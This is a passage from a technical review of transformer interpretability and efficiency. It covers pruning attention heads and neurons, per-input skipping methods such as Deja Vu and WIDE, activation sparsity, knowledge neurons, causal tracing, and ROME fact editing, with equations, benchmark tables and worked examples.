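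Something like this could explain the language-model results, but nobody has shown that it does. The prompt usually indicates the task, so a language model need not compromise in this way. A head could also hurt performance on a task for other reasons, as the copy-suppression head does when the right answer is a word that has already appeared.

### Scoring heads together

When either of two heads can do the same job, each looks dispensable on its own, and a method that removes the lowest-scoring heads will remove both. A better method would score heads as a group, or at least rescore the remaining heads after each removal. Voita's gates in effect score heads as a group, because training adjusts all the gates at once. Nguyen's search also tests combinations of heads, but only from ten that already help on their own.

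Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, try to avoid keeping duplicate heads. They record how much each head's attention differs between classes of input, such as positive and negative film reviews. They then group heads with similar profiles, keep the head with the highest gradient score in each group, and fine-tune the model. A curve-fitting rule sets the number of groups at roughly the point where more groups would add little variety.

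Livertovsky and colleagues tested their method on two sizes of BERT. On a task with five grades of sentiment, pruning the smaller model to 18% of its heads lowered its accuracy from 53.6% to 51.0%. Two other methods got about 38% with the same number of heads, but the comparison is unfair because those models were not fine-tuned after pruning. A third method, which trains gates and weights together much as Voita did, got 48.4%. On a different task, with the larger model and even fewer heads, this third method did slightly better than theirs, with 84.5% against 84.0%. Joint scoring may therefore help somewhat, but the large gaps are probably due more to fine-tuning.

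The grouping also compares heads only by where they attend, so it might treat a Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover as duplicates. Researchers who froze steady attention patterns found that low variance in a head's pattern doesn't mean the head should be removed.

The two best methods agreed little about which heads to keep. In one representative run, each kept 69 of the smaller model's 144 heads, and they shared 36, compared with about 33 expected by chance. When each kept only 26, they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Yet the methods' average accuracies were within 3 points of each other at both sizes. After retraining, very different sets of heads can perform similarly on one task, so it is doubtful that either set contains the only heads able to do it.

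### When pruning works in practice

Moderate pruning still works in most of the cases here. BERT lost 40% of its heads with no noticeable effect, and OPT-66B could lose half of its heads on several tasks, even when the heads were chosen using another task's ranking. Retraining allows much heavier pruning, as it did in the translation models.

The most impressive pruning results come from models used for a single task. Voita and colleagues retrained and tested their models on translation, and Livertovsky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of examples that they later tested it on. Retraining can repair the abilities needed for the retraining data, but there is no particular reason to expect it to restore others. A general-purpose language model has many abilities that those data don't cover.

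How much pruning counts as moderate depends on the model. When Xiang and colleagues removed half the weights from a Qwen-based model, using their best calibration data, its average score fell by 3.2 points. The same procedure lowered the average score of a Llama-based model of similar size by 15.2 points.

Pruning can save less time than one would expect from the number of components removed. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster when it processed many examples at once, but hardly any faster when it processed one at a time. Xiang and colleagues found that pruned reasoning models tended to write longer answers to hard problems, which uses up some of the time saved.

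Fixed pruning is a reasonable choice when the model's tasks are known in advance, the calibration and retraining data resemble those tasks, and the hardest and rarest cases are scored separately in testing. None of these conditions fully holds for a model that has to handle anything a user might ask, so it may be safer to keep all its components and choose which ones to skip for each input.

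## Can a model choose which components to skip for each input?

Context-dependence makes fixed pruning risky, but it also makes skipping components worthwhile. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the model receives five kinds of input, each of which needs a different 10, with no overlap. A fixed mask, which keeps the same neurons for every input, has to keep 50. A model that stores all 100 but runs only those the current input needs will run 10. If all five kinds of input needed the same 10, choosing neurons for each input would gain nothing.

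Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, called this property contextual sparsity, meaning that for any input, a small set of heads and neurons produces nearly the same output as the whole model. They tested for it in three of Meta's OPT models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, by running each input twice. In the first pass they recorded which heads and neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they ran only those. The predictions stayed similar even though the second pass left out, on average, up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons. Different inputs used different heads, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the heads could be permanently deleted.

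### Predicting what to run

The two-pass test saves no time, because the first pass runs everything. Deja Vu, the system that Liu and colleagues built, replaces the first pass with small networks that predict which components will produce large outputs:

1. While one layer runs, the predictors read the residual stream that entered it and score the heads and neurons of the next layer.
2. The GPU loads the weights of the high-scoring components only.
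3. The next layer runs with those components, while the predictors work on the layer after it.

The predictors have to be fast, since one MLP block of OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds. They can work a layer ahead because each layer changes the residual stream very little. From the second layer on, the cosine similarity between the stream at one layer and the next was about 0.99. The predictors for neurons were more than 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last layers. With about 75% of the model skipped, average accuracy on the benchmarks didn't fall, and the model generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with Nvidia's optimised software.

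Liu and colleagues also tried choosing which components to use based on each token's original embedding, which contains no information about the surrounding text. Accuracy then fell even when they skipped only half the model. The components needed to process a token evidently depend on its context as well as on the token itself.

Skipping attention heads adds a difficulty, because a head that skips one token may need that token's key and value vectors when it processes a later one. Deja Vu stores the skipped token's input vector so that the head can compute them if needed. Some later systems compute the key and value vectors for every head and skip only the rest of the head's computation.

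### Choosing for a batch, a prompt or a token

Later methods differ mainly in how often they choose. *Probe Pruning* (Le, Diao and colleagues, 2025) chooses once for each batch of texts. Before each attention or MLP block, it takes the 5% of texts and half of the tokens with the longest vectors in the residual stream and runs this small probe through the block. It combines the result with statistics from calibration data and earlier batches to score the heads and neurons, drops the lowest-scoring ones, and runs the whole batch through the rest. The probes use about 1.5% of the computation of a normal run.

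With 40% of LLaMA-2-7B pruned in this way, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.8, compared with 38.9 for FLAP, a fixed method, and 6.0 for the unpruned model. Part of the improvement over FLAP came from Le and colleagues' better importance score, which reduced perplexity to 29.7 even with a fixed mask. FLAP itself reached 18.5 when its calibration data came from Wikipedia instead of general web text, so most of the advantage was available to anyone who knew in advance what kind of text the model would receive. Both methods made attention 1.46 times as fast, but the MLP blocks ran 1.30 times as fast with probing and 1.57 times as fast with FLAP.

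In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose which neurons to use once for each prompt. A separate 302-million-parameter network takes the user's instruction as input and selects neurons in every layer, and the model uses that selection for the whole answer. They trained the two networks together so the main model could adapt to running with only some of its neurons. The table compares three alternatives with a 9-billion-parameter model that runs 3 billion parameters per prompt. The fixed alternative is a larger model pruned to 3 billion parameters and then trained to imitate a 12-billion-parameter model.

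| Benchmark (% correct) | Ordinary 3B model | Fixed pruning to 3B | 9B model, 3B chosen per prompt | Full 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three) | 34.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH | 31.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 81.7 |

Choosing which components to skip for each prompt beat fixed pruning on most benchmarks, but not on IFEval. For a 4,000-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.85 for the full model, and the next 100 tokens took 5.6 seconds, compared with 7.2.

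In the first layer, the predictor chose nearly the same neurons for every prompt. In higher layers, prompts about mathematics and physics shared many neurons with each other and far fewer with prompts about history or law. Selecting neurons once from a short description of the task, such as writing Python code, worked about as well as selecting them again for each question. These neurons seem to have fairly stable uses within a subject, but joint training may have encouraged this stability, so the results are weak evidence about models trained in the usual way.

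The most fine-grained approach is to choose components separately for each token. *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains small routers that switch groups of heads and groups of neurons on or off. It compares this method with DDP, which uses a fixed mask, and SkipGPT, which lets each token skip a whole attention or MLP block. All three aimed to skip half of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

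| Method | Only the selection trained | Model also fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing skipped | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| DDP: fixed parts of layers | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| SkipGPT: whole blocks, per token | 42.5 | 61.6 |
| WIDE: groups of heads and neurons, per token | 61.8 | 64.8 |

Without fine-tuning, SkipGPT did worse than the fixed mask. Choosing for each input is evidently not enough if the only options are to run or skip a whole block, since processing a token may require a few neurons from nearly every block. The choice is less stark in *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026), where the router sends a token through either the full MLP or a small trained substitute. WIDE made the models up to 1.68 times as fast at reading a prompt and 1.55 times as fast at generating text.

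The reduced models lost more of their original score when writing answers than when choosing between given ones. With the larger Qwen3-14B fine-tuned and half of it skipped, WIDE kept 97.6% of the original score on benchmarks that compare the likelihood of given answers, but 88.2% on those where the model writes its own. DDP kept only 65% on the benchmarks with written answers.

A router may treat some components the same way across inputs. *Elastic Attention* (2026) describes a router that gives each head either full attention or a reduced form that reads fewer tokens. Some heads got full attention on all six test tasks, others got the reduced form on all six, and the rest switched between tasks. A router's overhead can also outweigh its savings. In *VisHead-Spec* (2026), a small model drafts text about an image for a larger model to check. A learned router that decided token by token whether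 certain heads should read the image did no better than leaving those heads on.

### Models built to run in parts

Mixture-of-experts models are built to select components for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each layer has 128 experts and a router that picks eight of them for each token, so only about three billion of the model's 30 billion parameters are active at a time. Because the router is trained along with the experts, nobody has to work out afterwards which parts of the model a token needs.

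Because the experts change from token to token, all of them have to be quickly available, but the full model may not fit in a phone's working memory. In 2026, Apple combined experts with per-prompt selection in a 20-billion-parameter model for its devices. The device keeps the full model in flash storage, which is too slow for swapping weights at every token. The model therefore selects a set of experts when it reads the prompt and loads them into working memory alongside a large shared part that always runs. It periodically selects again as it writes. Depending on the request, it uses between one and four billion parameters at a time.

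### How many neurons does a token need?

How much these methods can save depends on how much of the computation matters. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that little of the computation matters, but the router had already excluded most of the experts, and they did not ablate the shared expert, which runs for every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

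The table gives the figures behind inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The figures cover the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, with loss allowed to rise by 2.9%.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
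| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, because the total grows faster than the share falls. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its roughly 37,000 neurons, or 14,000. The largest needs 21.5% of its roughly 1.3 million, or 286,000.

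The falling share means that a larger model could skip a larger fraction of its work. But the rising number makes it harder to explain everything a model does on one token, since the largest Gemma has about twenty times as many neurons to account for as the smallest. Explaining a single behaviour can take far fewer neurons, such as the 200 or so that reproduced Llama's choice between "is" and "are".

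Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found a similar trend by a different method. They keep just enough of a layer's largest activations to make up a fraction $p$ of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $p$ is 0.9, they keep the first two and set the other three to zero, which is 60% sparsity. The highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its benchmark accuracy tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, but it also varied considerably between tasks.

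Real systems will usually save less than such figures suggest. Goodfire, inneratom-ai and, for most purposes, Szatkowski and colleagues choose neurons using activations they have already computed. To save that computation, a system has to predict which neurons to skip. Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speed-up from sparse activations at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times, although systems designed for particular models and hardware have done better.

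### Errors, memory and batches

Predictors also have a calibration problem, because they learn from a sample of text. If a neuron matters only for rare inputs, the predictor sees few examples of when to run it. Deja Vu's predictors learned from 500 passages of web text, and Szatkowski and colleagues doubt that predictors or thresholds tuned on such samples will work equally well on every task. Self-repair may not correct a predictor's mistakes. A predictor that wrongly skips a main head may well skip the backup too, because the backup contributed little in the full-model runs from which the predictor learned.

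A selection made only once per prompt can go out of date. During training, Hou and colleagues selected neurons using only the first message of each conversation. If a user starts with a question about cooking and later asks for help with code, the neurons chosen for cooking may be a poor fit. Apple's periodic reselection should reduce this problem.

Skipping components also doesn't reduce the storage a model needs, because the system may need the skipped weights for the next input. Selecting components once per prompt can reduce working memory, as it does on Apple's devices.

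Large services have a further problem, because they process many users' requests together. A GPU can load a neuron's weights once and use them for the whole batch, but it has to load every neuron that any request needs. In the opening example, a batch with all five kinds of input needs 50 neurons again. If each request needed a random fraction $q$ of the neurons, a batch of $B$ requests would on average need the fraction

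$$1 - (1-q)^B$$

With $q = 0.1$, eight requests would use 57% of the neurons and 32 requests would use 97%. Real requests share more neurons than random ones would, and Liu and colleagues found that the number of neurons in use grew more slowly than the batch. Hou and colleagues suggest grouping requests that use similar neurons, but a service can't always wait for similar requests to arrive.

Batching affects attention heads less. A head reads each request's earlier tokens separately, so skipping it for one request saves that work even if other requests need the head. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) used this to generate text up to 2.2 times as fast with OPT models in large batches. OPT-66B needed 30% of its heads per token to stay within about one percentage point of its original average accuracy. In LLaMA 3.1 70B, groups of heads share the same stored vectors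 and have to be skipped together. That model needed 62.5% of its heads and ran 1.51 times as fast.

Accuracy can fall more on some benchmarks than it does on average. When LLaMA-2-7B ran half its heads, its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 59.4%, but its score on MMLU fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same number of heads for every token, and they suggest letting harder requests use more heads.

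## Is a fact stored in the same place however it is asked for?

A system that skips components can choose different neurons for each request, but an edit to a model's weights applies to every request. Anyone who wants to change a model's answer to "The capital of Ireland is" therefore needs to know whether the neurons that produce "Dublin" there also produce it after "Ireland has its capital in". Of the two classic methods for locating a fact, one scores individual neurons, and the other corrupts the model's representation of the subject and finds which internal states can restore the answer.

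### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron at the position of the blank. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation $w$, the score is

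$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers compute the score by raising the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up how the probability responds, a technique called integrated gradients. Integrating a slope gives the total change, so the score as defined here equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zero-ablating that one neuron. The score can therefore be close to zero for a neuron with a good backup, which is the usual weakness of ablation.

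The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the same fact in different words. Dai and colleagues had about nine for each kind of fact.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Discard the neurons that do not turn up for most of the prompts.

The third step removes neurons that help with the answer for other reasons, such as grammar or a particular word in the prompt. It assumes that all phrasings of a fact share the neurons that express it. Dai and colleagues started with a cut-off of 70% of the prompts and adjusted it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The resulting average of 4.13 is therefore largely a product of the settings, and the method guarantees that most phrasings share the selected neurons.

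The neurons it finds affect the model's recall of the facts. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for being highly active had almost no effect. On new sentences from the web, with the answer blanked out wherever it appeared, the knowledge neurons fired much more when the sentence had contained both the subject and the answer than when it had contained only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital also fired more strongly in sentences that called Dublin the capital than in one that called it an iconic destination, so their activation depends on more than whether the missing word is "Dublin".

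But a fall of 29% would only take a probability of 0.50 down to about 0.36, so most of what produces the answer is evidently elsewhere. Some of the neurons are also involved in more than one fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues removed the 20 neurons that most often came up for places of birth, perplexity rose by 107% on prompts about birthplaces and by 1% on other facts. These neurons may help the model to name anyone's birthplace.

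### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each prompt through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
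3. **Restoration run.** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and let everything after it recompute.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.40 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the third run, where the researchers restore one state. That state's indirect effect is 0.20, out of a total effect of 0.35.

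Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the answer has to be there by then.

To find which earlier components contributed to the large effect at layer 15, Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and of attention separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored a clean state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those in higher layers mostly still did. Freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference. So the early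 states seem to help mainly by giving the middle-layer MLPs the right input.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. The paper tested this by rewriting the weights of one of these MLPs.

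The two methods locate facts in different places. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, at the blank, while Meng and colleagues pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, at the subject. The models differ, but the token position also affects whether rewording should change the activations. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its state at "Needle" can't depend on later words. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle can be found in the city of" therefore produce the same activations there, as does any other prompt that starts with "The Space Needle", including one about its height. At the end of the prompt, the state can depend on the whole prompt, so different wordings can activate different neurons.

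### Do rephrased questions use the same neurons?

Dai and colleagues assumed that different phrasings share neurons and threw out those that were not shared. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, instead measured how many were shared. They took 27,610 facts, found the neurons for each phrasing separately, and calculated a consistency score. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neurons for the *i*th of *k* phrasings, the strict version divides the number of neurons found for all phrasings by the number found for any:

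$$CS_{\text{strict}} = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cap \dots \cap \mathcal{N}_k|}{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k|}$$

The version they used is more lenient and counts a neuron as shared if it turns up for at least two phrasings:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for two or more phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

Suppose the method finds neurons 1, 2 and 3 for the first phrasing, 2, 3 and 4 for the second, and 3, 5 and 6 for the third, which makes six different neurons. Only neuron 3 is in all three sets, so the strict score is 1/6, or 0.17. Neurons 2 and 3 are each in at least two sets, so the lenient score is 2/6, or 0.33.

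Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its lenient score was below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with three methods of finding the neurons, including Dai's.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, by each method | Inconsistent by all three | Average score of the "consistent" facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 |

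In LLaMA3-8b, all three methods classified 77% of facts as inconsistent. These facts scored about 0.03 on average, meaning about 97% of the neurons appeared for only one phrasing.

Chen and colleagues also report a very large statistical difference between the scores of consistent and inconsistent facts. This adds little, because they used those same scores to sort the facts into the two groups, and splitting almost any set of numbers at a threshold produces groups with different averages.

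### Erasing a fact

A better test is whether the neurons found for one phrasing matter for the others. Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the output weights of the relevant neurons to zero. They tried this with only the neurons found for one phrasing of a question, and with the union of those found for all its phrasings. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8b. The first two scores measure how well the erasure worked on the original question and on its rephrasings, and the third measures how well the model still answered unrelated questions. Higher is better for all three.

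| Facts and neurons erased | Original question | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, one question's neurons | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, one question's neurons | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent, union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent, union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For consistent facts, erasing one question's neurons worked about as well on the rephrasings as on the question. For inconsistent facts, it worked slightly better on the question than it did for consistent facts, but hardly at all on the rephrasings. Picking neurons more or less at random should have given similar results for both kinds of fact, so the scores do reflect something about how the model answers. Replacing a fact with a new one showed the same pattern, scoring 0.29 on rephrasings for consistent facts and 0.08 for inconsistent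 ones.

Still, even on the original question, the erasure scored only about a third. Whatever the neurons contribute, the model can often answer without them.

The results for the union are harder to interpret. A low consistency score means the sets overlap little, so the union for an inconsistent fact tends to contain more neurons. Perplexity could double just because Chen and colleagues removed so many. The score on unrelated questions also fell to 0.50, so the 0.40 on rephrasings may reflect general damage more than the loss of this fact. Still, the result shows that erasing every neuron in the union is not a practical way to remove one fact.

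### Does attention choose the neurons?

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called query localisation, in which neurons are tied to the query (the question as worded) rather than to the fact, and attention selects which neurons the model uses to answer.

For the first part, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons while the model answered one phrasing of a question. The neurons found for that phrasing had the largest effect on the answer. When the fact was inconsistent, those found for other phrasings had much less effect, especially the neurons shared by all the other phrasings. But an inconsistent fact has few or no such shared neurons, so changing them could hardly have a large effect.

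For the second part, Chen and colleagues found tokens that received unusually high attention from a head and reduced that attention. The knowledge neurons for that phrasing of the question became less active, and the right answer became less probable. Randomly chosen neurons, and neurons found for other phrasings, changed much less. Amplifying the attention affected the answer less than reducing it did. They take this as further evidence that attention selects neurons and doesn't store facts, since amplifying it can't help much if it already selects the right neurons.

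These experiments show that the neurons depend on attention, but not that attention chooses among several stored copies of a fact. Attention is an MLP's only source of information about other words in the prompt. When the wording changes, attention can bring different information to the end of the prompt, and the same fixed neurons then respond differently. The smaller effects of amplification are also expected if attention simply passes on information that the neurons already receive enough of. "Selection" is a reasonable name for the outcome, but it doesn't identify a separate mechanism.

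### How much of the inconsistency comes from the method?

Even the "consistent" facts have low average consistency scores, ranging from 0.14 to 0.30 depending on the model, method and threshold. This means that 70–86% of their neurons appeared for only one phrasing. Chen and colleagues conclude that consistent facts are just a special case of inconsistent ones. Another possibility is that the methods include many neurons that have little to do with the fact, for both kinds of fact.

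A few extra neurons per phrasing can make a fact look inconsistent. Suppose all nine phrasings of a fact use the same four neurons, and the method finds these four every time, plus five more that respond only to that phrasing's wording. The method then finds 4 + 45 = 49 neurons in total, of which 4 are shared, so the consistency score is 0.08. The fact counts as inconsistent even though the same four neurons contribute to the answer every time. Dai and colleagues expected such extra neurons and discarded them in their third step, but the consistency score includes them. Chen and colleagues made the score more lenient to allow for errors in locating neurons, but this only helps when the method *misses* a shared neuron for some phrasings, because extra neurons still increase the denominator.

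All three methods are versions of integrated gradients and could share its faults, so their agreement is also less reassuring than it seems. Meng and colleagues found this family of methods less informative than causal tracing, which Chen and colleagues did not use to calculate the scores.

The strongest reason to think that inconsistent facts have shared neurons comes from Chen and colleagues' own improved method. It scores each neuron across all the phrasings of a fact, rewarding a high average and penalising variation:

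$$CAS = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the neuron's scores over the phrasings and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A neuron that scores 0.5 on each of three phrasings gets 0.35. One that scores 1.5 on the first and 0 on the others has the same mean but gets only 0.14.

Erasing the neurons that this method chose for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored 0.34 on the original question and 0.30 on the rephrasings, and perplexity rose by only 9%. These results are about as good as those for consistent facts. One fixed set of neurons can therefore affect many phrasings of a supposedly inconsistent fact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons belong only to the query. The result may be somewhat worse on entirely new wordings, because the method chooses neurons using phrasings of the same fact it is tested on.

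Yavuz found that groups of neurons had similar effects across wordings, which also suggests more stability than the consistency scores do. But Yavuz also found several groups that could each change the answer. In such a model, a method that ranks neurons by their individual effects might favour one group for one wording and a different group for another. Erasing the first group would then leave the second intact, which would be consistent with the low score on rephrasings.

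The consistency score needs a baseline for how much the located neurons change when nothing important has changed, such as when a prompt gains a comma. In the study of word-copying circuits, a baseline like this showed that most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

It would also help to run the same analysis on a model with random weights, which knows no facts. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution methods, and even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty,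 and testing it against specific alternatives. For a knowledge neuron, one alternative is that it responds to the relation or the wording, whatever the subject.

### Distributed, query-dependent or unreadable?

When researchers say that a fact has no fixed location, they may mean different things:

- A fact is *distributed* if many components contribute to the answer, so that removing a few usually leaves it in place.
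- A fact is *query-dependent* if rewording the question changes which components contribute.
- A fact is *unreadable* if the components that contribute have no recognisable connection with it.

None of these implies the others. The same 200 neurons could contribute to every phrasing of a fact, which would make the fact distributed but not query-dependent. Or each phrasing could rely on its own three easily interpreted neurons.

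There is good evidence that facts are generally distributed across many neurons. Dai's knowledge neurons account for a modest part of the answer's probability, and Chen's erasures mostly fail even on the original question. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The number probably varies a lot between facts, since removing 18 neurons was enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* riddle.

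The evidence for query-dependence is weaker. Erasing the neurons found with one phrasing often doesn't erase the fact for another, so the neurons' contributions change somewhat with the wording. But the method behind the 77% figure also picks up neurons for the wording itself, and the better-chosen neurons carry over to other phrasings. It seems most likely that some neurons contribute to most phrasings and others to only a few. This mixture may also differ by position, because in a left-to-right model the computation at the subject can't depend on how the sentence continues.

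Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, and they describe facts as recalled through several interpretable paths. Chen's results don't address whether facts are interpretable. If one neuron responded to "capital of" and another to "seat of government", both would be easy to interpret even though they serve different phrasings. But an interpretable neuron can still serve more than one fact, as the "John" neuron does, so someone could understand its part in an answer and still be unable to change it without affecting something else.

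If a model can reach a fact by several paths, blocking one of them may not remove the fact. Shone and Dunlap's work on safety applications may offer an example. They examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

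## Why do edits to a fact fail in other contexts?

An edit can change a model's answer by making one part of the model promote the new answer more strongly, without finding every neuron behind the old one. Meng and colleagues did this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they built to test what causal tracing had suggested about middle-layer MLPs. ROME almost always works on the prompt used to make the edit, but it can fail when somebody asks for the same fact in another way.

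### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer's output is $Wk$, where $k$ is the list of its neurons' activations and the columns of the matrix $W$ are the neurons' output vectors. Meng and colleagues treat the layer as a memory in which a key $k$ retrieves a value $Wk$. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.) On this view, the last token of "The Space Needle" produces a key for the tower, and the value contains what the layer adds about the tower, such as its city.

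To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The activations at the subject's last token vary with the text before it. ROME therefore puts 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens in front of the subject and averages the activations, which gives $k_*$.
2. **Choose the new value.** ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
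3. **Change the weights.** ROME replaces $W$ with a matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ exactly and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

The formula for the third step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly neurons tend to be active together. Its inverse, $C^{-1}$, steers the edit away from directions that many other keys share. The change is called "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

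MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### When the key changes

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that applies. It equals one when $k = k_*$ and shrinks as the key becomes less like the edited one.

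In an example with invented numbers, a layer has two neurons, $k_* = (2, 0)$, and $C$ is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The share is then half of the key's first number. The model originally prefers "Seattle" to "Paris" by 5 logits in every case, and the full edit adds 8 logits in favour of "Paris".

| Subject and context | Key | Share of the edit | Paris minus Seattle after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
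| The Space Needle, after a typical opening | (2, 0) | 100% | +3 |
| The Space Needle, after a different opening | (1.5, 1) | 75% | +1 |
| The Space Needle, after a long unrelated passage | (0.5, 2) | 25% | −3 |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0, 2) | 0% | −5 |

In the third row, the edit is still in the weights, but its effect is too small to change the answer. An edit can also affect facts it wasn't meant to change. If the other landmark had the key (1.5, 1), the edit would change its location to Paris too.

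Rewording what comes after the subject can't change the key, so the edited layer still writes the same vector. But later components have to turn that vector into an answer, and ROME chose $v_*$ using one wording.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME edits one fixed layer, chosen from causal-tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, editing that fact in the layer where its own traces are strongest should work better. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact separately and edited it at various layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

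At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when the traces were stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% presumably comes from the last layer doing badly. But the lack of variation can't account for the whole result, since they also found no useful relationship when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or on similar subjects. They then tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The strongest relationship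 came from an artificial task that added noise to the subject, as tracing does.

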